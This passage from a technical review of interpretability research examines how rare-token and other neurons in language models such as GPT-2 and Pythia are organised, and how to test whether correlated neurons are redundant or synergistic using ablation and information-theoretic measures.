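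Shilov and colleagues compared such criteria within a single procedure. When they ranked neurons by activation alone instead of attribution, the communities explained only 2.5 to 2.7 per cent of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled communities did. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because neurons that influence the output score higher on the tests, and attribution had already selected the neurons in the shuffled communities. Even so, the result suggests that activation graphs, which both rare-token studies use, are a poor guide to which neurons produce a prediction together.

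The range of layers searched also affects which groups a method can find. The "an" community has one neuron in each of its six layers, so a graph of any single layer would contain at most one member and no links between members. Liu and colleagues looked for communities only among final-layer neurons, so their conclusion that rare-token neurons are not modular does not apply to groups that extend across layers.

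Shilov and colleagues haven't tested community discovery on the rare-token neurons either, because they left out the last two layers. The communities they found with the most similar function raise or lower the probability of particular tokens, and are concentrated in the last layers they searched. For example, two neurons in layer 29 suppress the word "fractions", and removing them raised its probability from 0.21 to 0.74 in one prompt.

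### The nine in ten prompts without an explanation

Shilov and colleagues found no community that passed their tests in even one layer for 89.7 per cent of prompts. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that small, reusable groups of neurons produce most predictions, because the search was large and didn't start from tasks people had chosen. Raising the maximum community size from 16 to 128 neurons increased coverage, the share of prompts with at least one passing community, only from 6.7 to 10.3 per cent. Using fourteen resolutions instead of six brought it to 10.4 per cent. Using ten times as many prompts also made little difference, with 9.9 per cent coverage in the experiment on one million prompts, although the two evaluations were not identical.

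The unexplained prompts are weaker evidence that the computation is distributed over many neurons, because a prediction may depend on a few neurons in a combination that rarely recurs. Such a prediction would be sparse but not modular, and the method of Shilov and colleagues would miss it. They note that earlier work could often reduce a single prediction to a small set of neurons.

The search also misses some groups because of its design. It records only five neurons per layer for each prompt, which makes it hard to find a group that uses forty neurons in one layer. At each resolution a neuron can belong to only one community, so a neuron with several functions may be separated from some of its partners. The search also misses mechanisms that involve earlier tokens, because it covers only the last one. A prompt also remains unexplained if removing all MLP neurons from the tested layers changes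 the prediction too little, but this doesn't show how the neurons in those layers are organised. Counting how many prompts fail each test would help to separate these cases.

Shilov and colleagues excluded the last two layers because influence there seemed to be spread over more neurons, even for individual prompts. This is a more direct hint in favor of the distributed account of rare-token neurons, but they give it as a reason for leaving the layers out, not as a tested result.

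### When to use a search

Measuring effective dimensionality is better than searching when the group of neurons is already fixed and the aim is to find out how strongly they depend on one another. The measurement takes seconds and needs only the activation matrix. A search should be used to find out whether a model has modules or which neurons support some behaviour, because effective dimensionality cannot show either.

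For rare-token neurons, a search makes most sense after the dimensionality measurement and its controls. If the reduction survives those controls, the next step is the whole-layer community test from the previous section, with links based on attribution instead of correlation. In the final layer, a neuron's attribution is its activation times $g \cdot u_i$, where $g$ is the gradient at the end of the residual stream and $u_i$ is the neuron's output vector. Computing this takes only one forward pass and the gradient through the final normalisation and unembedding. Influence in that layer appears to be widely spread, so the search should record far more than five neurons per prompt.

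Researchers can also measure the effective dimensionality of the groups a search finds, but they need to measure it on text the search did not use. A search that links neurons by correlation selects groups with low effective dimensionality, partly because of chance correlations in the text it used. The measurement is more informative when the search links neurons by influence, because neurons that affect the same predictions can still have nearly independent activations.

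## Testing whether correlated neurons compute together

Neurons may be correlated only because they respond to the same input feature. They may also be redundant, so that each can replace the others, or synergistic, so that together they produce an effect that none produces alone. In September 2025, Liu and colleagues wrote that rare-token neurons operate as "functionally integrated units". Their evidence was the neurons' lower effective dimensionality, and none of the rare-token papers reports the effect of removing the neurons as a group.

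### One activation matrix, three kinds of group

An invented example shows why the activations cannot settle the matter. Neurons A and B are in the final layer and always fire together, so their effective dimensionality is 1 by any linear measure. They fire where the next word is "dogs" and the candidates are "cat", "cats", "dog" and "dogs". Without the two neurons, all four candidates have the same score and the loss is $\ln 4$, or 1.386. The neurons' output vectors could change those scores in three ways:

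- In the additive group, A raises both plurals by 4 and B raises both "dog" words by 4.
- In the redundant group, A and B each raise "dogs" by 4.
- In the synergistic group, A lowers "cat" and "cats" by 4, and B lowers "dog" by 4.

The table shows how much the loss rises when neurons are removed. For simplicity, we assume that the neurons fire so rarely that their mean activation is practically zero, and that the final normalisation stays fixed.

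| Group | Without A | Without B | Sum | Without both | Both minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.675 | 0.675 | 1.350 | 1.350 | 0 |
| Redundant | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.105 | 1.385 | +1.280 |
| Synergistic | 1.051 | 0.658 | 1.709 | 1.333 | −0.376 |

In the additive group, one neuron determines the number and the other determines the animal, so neither depends on the other. In the redundant group, either neuron alone is nearly enough, so only removing both does serious damage. In the synergistic group, removing one neuron lets some wrong candidates back in, so removing the second does less additional harm. This effect grows with the number of wrong candidates. If each neuron completely suppressed a different 50 of 100 wrong candidates, removing either would increase the loss by 3.9, and removing both would increase it by only 4.6.

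A joint effect larger than the sum of the individual effects indicates redundancy, and a smaller one indicates synergy, though it is easy to get these the wrong way round. All three groups have the same activation matrix, so any measure computed from it has the same value for each group.

### Removing neurons singly and together

For a group $G$ of final-layer neurons, joint mean ablation turns the residual stream $h$ into

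$$h^{(G)} = h + \sum_{i \in G} (\bar a_i - a_i)\,u_i.$$

Let $\Delta_G$ be the loss after this change minus the original loss, and $\Delta_i$ the same difference for neuron $i$ alone. The quantity of interest is the excess,

$$I_G = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Delta_G - \sum_{i \in G}\Delta_i\Bigr].$$

The test has five steps:

1. On documents that played no part in choosing the neurons, ablate each neuron alone and record the signed change in loss at every token.
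2. Ablate the whole group at once on the same tokens.
3. Compute the excess, with error bars over whole passages.
4. Do the same for random groups and for matched groups.
5. Repeat everything with the scale of the final normalisation held fixed.

In a large group, redundancy in some pairs may cancel synergy in others, so the group's excess can hide a mixture of the two. Fifty neurons form 1,225 pairs, and researchers can test them all because each ablation requires recomputing only the final normalisation and the unembedding.

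The test must use signed changes in loss. The rare-token papers rank neurons by absolute change, but summing absolute changes creates apparent synergy where there is none. Suppose the effects of 50 neurons are exactly additive, but each neuron helps on some tokens and harms on others, independently of the others. Most of these effects cancel when all 50 neurons are removed, so the average absolute change for the group is only about a seventh of the sum of the averages for each neuron removed alone. With signed changes, the group's effect equals the sum of the individual effects, so the excess is zero.

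The matched neurons should have individual effects of similar size, as well as similar variance and firing rates, because large effects interact more than small ones even when the neurons don't compute together. Neurons that are influential on common tokens are the natural candidates for matching.

### Why unrelated neurons interact

If the normalisation scale is held fixed, removing a group of final-layer neurons changes each token's score by exactly the sum of the changes from removing each neuron alone. If the loss rises by more than the sum of the individual increases, the excess arises after these neurons, in the normalisation or in the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities.

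The contribution of the softmax follows from the curvature of the loss. Let $c_i(v)$ be the amount that one unit of neuron $i$'s activation adds to the score of token $v$. For small effects, the excess of neurons $i$ and $j$ at one position is approximately

$$I_{ij} \approx (a_i - \bar a_i)(a_j - \bar a_j)\,\mathrm{Cov}_p(c_i, c_j),$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}_p$ is a covariance over the vocabulary that weights each token by its predicted probability. It is positive if the neurons push the same plausible tokens in the same direction. If this overlap is similar at all positions, the average excess is the covariance of the two activations multiplied by the overlap of their outputs. Effective dimensionality contains information only about the first of these factors.

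Neurons that fire together and raise the same tokens will look redundant, even if each would work the same way without the other. Those that fire together but oppose each other will look synergistic. The boosting and suppressing groups of rare-token neurons are weakly correlated and have opposite effects on rare tokens, so it is better to test them separately first. Testing them as one group could make cancellation look like synergy.

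The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its length, which depends on every neuron at once. Suppose the rest of the stream has length 10, and two neurons each add a vector of length 10, at right angles to the stream and to each other. The total length is 17.3. Removing one neuron reduces it to 14.1, which raises the rest of the stream's contribution to every score by 22 per cent. Removing both reduces it to 10, which raises that contribution by 73 per cent. Adding the two single effects would predict only 45 per cent.

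In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the normalisation in GPT-2 models with a fixed scale and fine-tuned the models to work without it. They also estimated each attention head's effect on the correct token's score while treating the normalisation scale as constant. In the original GPT-2 Small, these estimates were off by 49 per cent of the average effect. The error was zero in the model without normalisation.

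They also mean-ablated the three strongest confidence neurons (another name for entropy neurons) in GPT-2 Medium. Ablating any of the three raised the loss in the original model but had no effect on the loss in the model without normalisation. The effect also shrank considerably in a control model fine-tuned with its normalisation in place, so fine-tuning probably accounts for part of the change.

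Most neurons in the final layer have little effect through this route. Stolfo and colleagues compared the effect of 100 random neurons with and without a fixed scale and found no significant difference. A group that includes several entropy neurons could still show a large excess, and the fifth step of the test would reveal this.

Disabling components in earlier layers can produce more interesting interactions, because later components respond to the change. Stolfo and colleagues disabled three attention heads that detect repeated text and recorded the activation of an entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small. Disabling one of the heads lowered the activation substantially. Disabling either of the others had little effect on its own but lowered the activation further once the first was disabled, as expected if the heads are partly redundant.

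### Similar weights and heavy-tailed spectra

Liu and her co-authors also looked for signs of coordination in the neurons' weights. The table gives two results from their May paper, with the models ordered by residual stream width. Each cell lists values for the boosting, suppressing and random groups, in that order.

| Model | Width | Average cosine similarity of weight vectors | Hill exponent |
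|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 0.141 / 0.165 / 0.021 | 4.30 / 3.97 / 6.37 |
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 0.109 / 0.122 / 0.089 | 2.12 / 1.57 / 6.74 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 0.107 / 0.133 / 0.054 | 3.80 / 3.43 / 7.56 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 0.028 / 0.092 / 0.041 | 3.30 / 1.84 / 8.31 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 0.095 / 0.095 / 0.009 | 2.01 / 1.68 / 9.33 |

The weight vectors of rare-token neurons are more alike than those of random neurons in nine of the ten groups, though only slightly in GPT-2 Small. An average of 0.107 would result if each vector had a cosine similarity of 0.33 with a single common direction.

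Liu and colleagues probably used input weights rather than output weights. The similarity between boosting and suppressing neurons is 0.054 to 0.146, about as high as the similarity within each group. This would be strange for output vectors, because the two groups have opposite effects on rare tokens. If so, the similarity is evidence that the neurons share an input feature, but it doesn't show whether they are redundant or synergistic, because both depend on the outputs.

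The Hill exponent describes how unequal the largest eigenvalues of a matrix are. Liu and colleagues take the weight vectors of a group as the rows of a matrix $W$ with $d$ columns, compute $WW^{\top}/d$ and sort its eigenvalues from largest to smallest. The exponent is

$$\alpha = \left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_k}\right]^{-1},$$

where $k$ is the number of eigenvalues counted as the tail. They choose $k$ so that the tail starts at the peak of the eigenvalue distribution. If the share of eigenvalues above $x$ falls as $x^{-\alpha}$, the formula estimates $\alpha$. A tail of 8, 4, 2 and 1 gives 0.96, while a tail of 1.6, 1.4, 1.2 and 1 gives 4.0. A low exponent therefore means a heavy tail, with a few eigenvalues far larger than the rest.

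The rare-token groups have exponents of 1.57 to 4.30, compared with 6.37 to 9.33 for random groups. In their conference abstract, Liu and colleagues interpret the lower exponents as stronger functional specialisation, based on the theory of Heavy-Tailed Self-Regularization, which links heavy tails in trained weights to the learning of useful features. Under this theory, exponents below 2 usually count as heavy-tailed. Only three of the ten rare-token groups fall below 2, and all three are suppressing groups in GPT-2.

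The difference from random groups is too large to dismiss as noise. With 25 eigenvalues in the tail, the standard error of a Hill exponent is about 20 per cent if the tail follows a power law. Similar weights could explain the difference, but so could unequal weight vector lengths. The calculation does not scale the vectors to equal length, so a few long ones produce a heavy tail even if all the vectors are orthogonal. In that case, the eigenvalues are the squared lengths divided by $d$.

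Unequal weight-vector lengths could plausibly explain the heavy tails, at least if the calculation used output weights. Selecting neurons by ablation favours those with long output vectors, and entropy neurons have unusually long ones. In GPT-2 Small, the rare-token groups have nearly the same average similarity as the random group, yet their exponents are less than a third as large. Pythia-70M has the most similar weight vectors of all and the highest exponents among the rare-token groups. Both results fit poorly with the idea that shared directions produce the heavy tails. Rescaling every weight vector to length 1 and repeating the calculation would show how much of the difference in exponents remains.

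The random exponents also rise steadily with model width, as they would for unrelated vectors. Random vectors with more entries are closer to perpendicular, so their eigenvalues are more nearly equal. This geometric effect partly explains why the gap between rare-token and random groups grows in larger models.

Even a heavy tail that remained after rescaling would show only that the neurons' weights share directions, so the ablation test would still be needed. Heavy-tailed input weights are compatible with all three groups in the invented example, because those groups differ only in their outputs. Heavy-tailed output weights would show that some neurons write in similar directions, which makes redundancy more likely if they also fire on the same tokens.

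### Seven consensus neurons and an exception handler

Two studies of GPT-2 Small by Peter Balogh, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* and *Darkness Visible*, come closest to a joint-ablation test on final-layer neurons. Both examine the seven consensus neurons and neuron 2123, which Balogh calls an "exception handler". In the first study, neuron 2123 fired on 94.7 per cent of the tokens where none of the seven fired, and on 0.5 per cent of those where all seven did.

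The exclusivity figures of 93 to 98 per cent overstate how closely the neurons are related. Balogh defines exclusivity as the share of tokens on which only one neuron of a pair fires, out of those on which at least one does. Neuron 2123 fires on 11.3 per cent of tokens and the consensus neuron N2 on 78.3 per cent. If they fired independently, their exclusivity would be 89 per cent, compared with the measured 95.7 per cent. If each neuron is treated as either on or off, the counts give a correlation of about −0.40.

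Balogh confirmed this with a control, drawing 1,000 random sets of seven neurons that fire on more than half of all tokens, plus one that fires on 1 to 10 per cent. In 220 sets, the average exclusivity was higher than the real group's 95.8 per cent. However, the rare neuron's firing rate in the real group drops by 94 points as the number of active consensus neurons rises from zero to seven, and the largest drop in any random set was 53.5 points. High exclusivity is therefore unremarkable for neurons with such different firing rates, but the steady relationship with the whole set of seven is specific to these neurons. The control is imperfect because Balogh had picked the real neurons for their contrasting behaviour.

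The number of active consensus neurons also predicts how much the layer contributes. Removing the whole layer raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) by 43.3 per cent where none of the seven fired, but by only 10.1 per cent where all of them did. In the second study, Balogh measured the layer's effect on the probability of the correct token:

| Active consensus neurons | Average change in probability due to the layer |
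|---|---|
| 0 | +0.187 |
| 2 | +0.045 |
| 4 | +0.014 |
| 5 | −0.004 |
| 7 | −0.020 |

Balogh concludes from an average of probabilities that the layer does harm when five or more consensus neurons agree, which was the case for 89 per cent of tokens. But the layer lowers perplexity at every level of agreement, including full agreement. The two measures can give different results because perplexity depends heavily on tokens with a very low probability, which barely affect an average of probabilities.

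Setting neuron 2123 to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1 per cent at every level of agreement, so the neuron contributes almost nothing to the prediction. Balogh calls it diagnostic rather than causal. Its activity is a good indicator of when the layer matters, but other neurons produce the layer's effect.

In the second study, Balogh sorted 20 neurons associated with the exception handler into three tiers and also removed them in groups, setting each tier to zero.

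| Neurons removed | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Core (5 neurons, including 2123) | +0.2% |
| Differentiators (10 neurons) | +1.3% |
| Specialists (5 neurons) | −0.3% |
| All 20 | +2.1% |

The core neurons nearly always fire together on the tokens where neuron 2123 is strongly active, and they supply 54 per cent of the output norm there. But removing them has hardly any effect on average, so their tightly coordinated activity has little joint importance, at least for overall prediction.

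The joint effect is 2.1 per cent, well above the 1.2 per cent total of the separate changes. Taken at face value, this suggests that the tiers are partly redundant. But Balogh set activations to zero instead of their means, and did not check whether matched random groups show a similar excess. Balogh also did not report effects for most of the individual neurons, so the test cannot show whether neurons within a tier are redundant.

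Four of the 20 neurons (584, 2123, 2378 and 2910) are entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues identified in the same layer. Their effects could well be non-additive because of the final normalisation, even if they do not cooperate in any other way. The overlap also casts doubt on some of the labels. Balogh describes neurons 584 and 2378 as a pair that suppresses wrong candidates, but entropy neurons have little direct effect on any token's score.

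Firing rates also differ between the two studies. With a threshold of 0.1, neuron 2123 fires on 11.3 per cent of tokens in the first and 70.9 per cent in the second. The second study applies its threshold to the absolute value of the activation, which may account for part of the gap. Balogh did not find the same pattern in GPT-2 Medium or Large, but looked only at the same neuron numbers, which refer to unrelated neurons in a different model. It is therefore unknown whether larger models have a similar arrangement.

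### Measuring redundancy and synergy as information

Information theory defines redundancy and synergy without ablation. Information about a target is redundant if it is available from either of two units alone, and synergistic if it is available only from both together. In the standard example of synergy, the target is 1 when exactly one of two independent fair coins lands heads, and 0 otherwise. Seeing one coin doesn't help predict the target, but seeing both is enough to determine it.

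The coins are uncorrelated and fill two dimensions, so synergy in this sense does not require low effective dimensionality. Exact copies fill one dimension and cannot carry synergistic information, because the second copy adds nothing to the first. Low dimensionality is, if anything, evidence of redundancy rather than synergy.

Fully decomposing the information in many units is intractable. Researchers therefore decompose it for every pair and combine the results to rank individual units, as *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) explains. This ranking can miss synergy that appears only among three or more units.

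*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) ranked the attention heads of three open models, and the experts of a fourth, DeepSeek V2 Lite Chat, from most synergistic to most redundant. Removing the most synergistic units first changed the models' behaviour more than removing units in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of attention heads reduced performance on mathematics problems more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to the most redundant heads reduced performance least. The synergistic core is absent in untrained networks.

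These experiments show that the ranking identifies important units. They do not establish that the units work jointly, because they compare one group with another rather than a group's effect with the sum of its members' effects. Heads that each matter a great deal independently would give the same result. Disturbing redundant heads does limited damage, as redundancy predicts, but so would disturbing unimportant heads.

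*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses a different measure, from cooperative game theory, which scores groups of attention heads by how far their joint information exceeds what their smaller subgroups would predict. Every triple of heads tested in three models had a negative score, which indicates redundancy. The result applies to early layers, where attention heads often behave alike. Scores for pairs could not have been negative under the approximation used. Applying such measures to rare-token neurons would require a target, such as the identity of the next token, because activations alone do not determine what the information is about.
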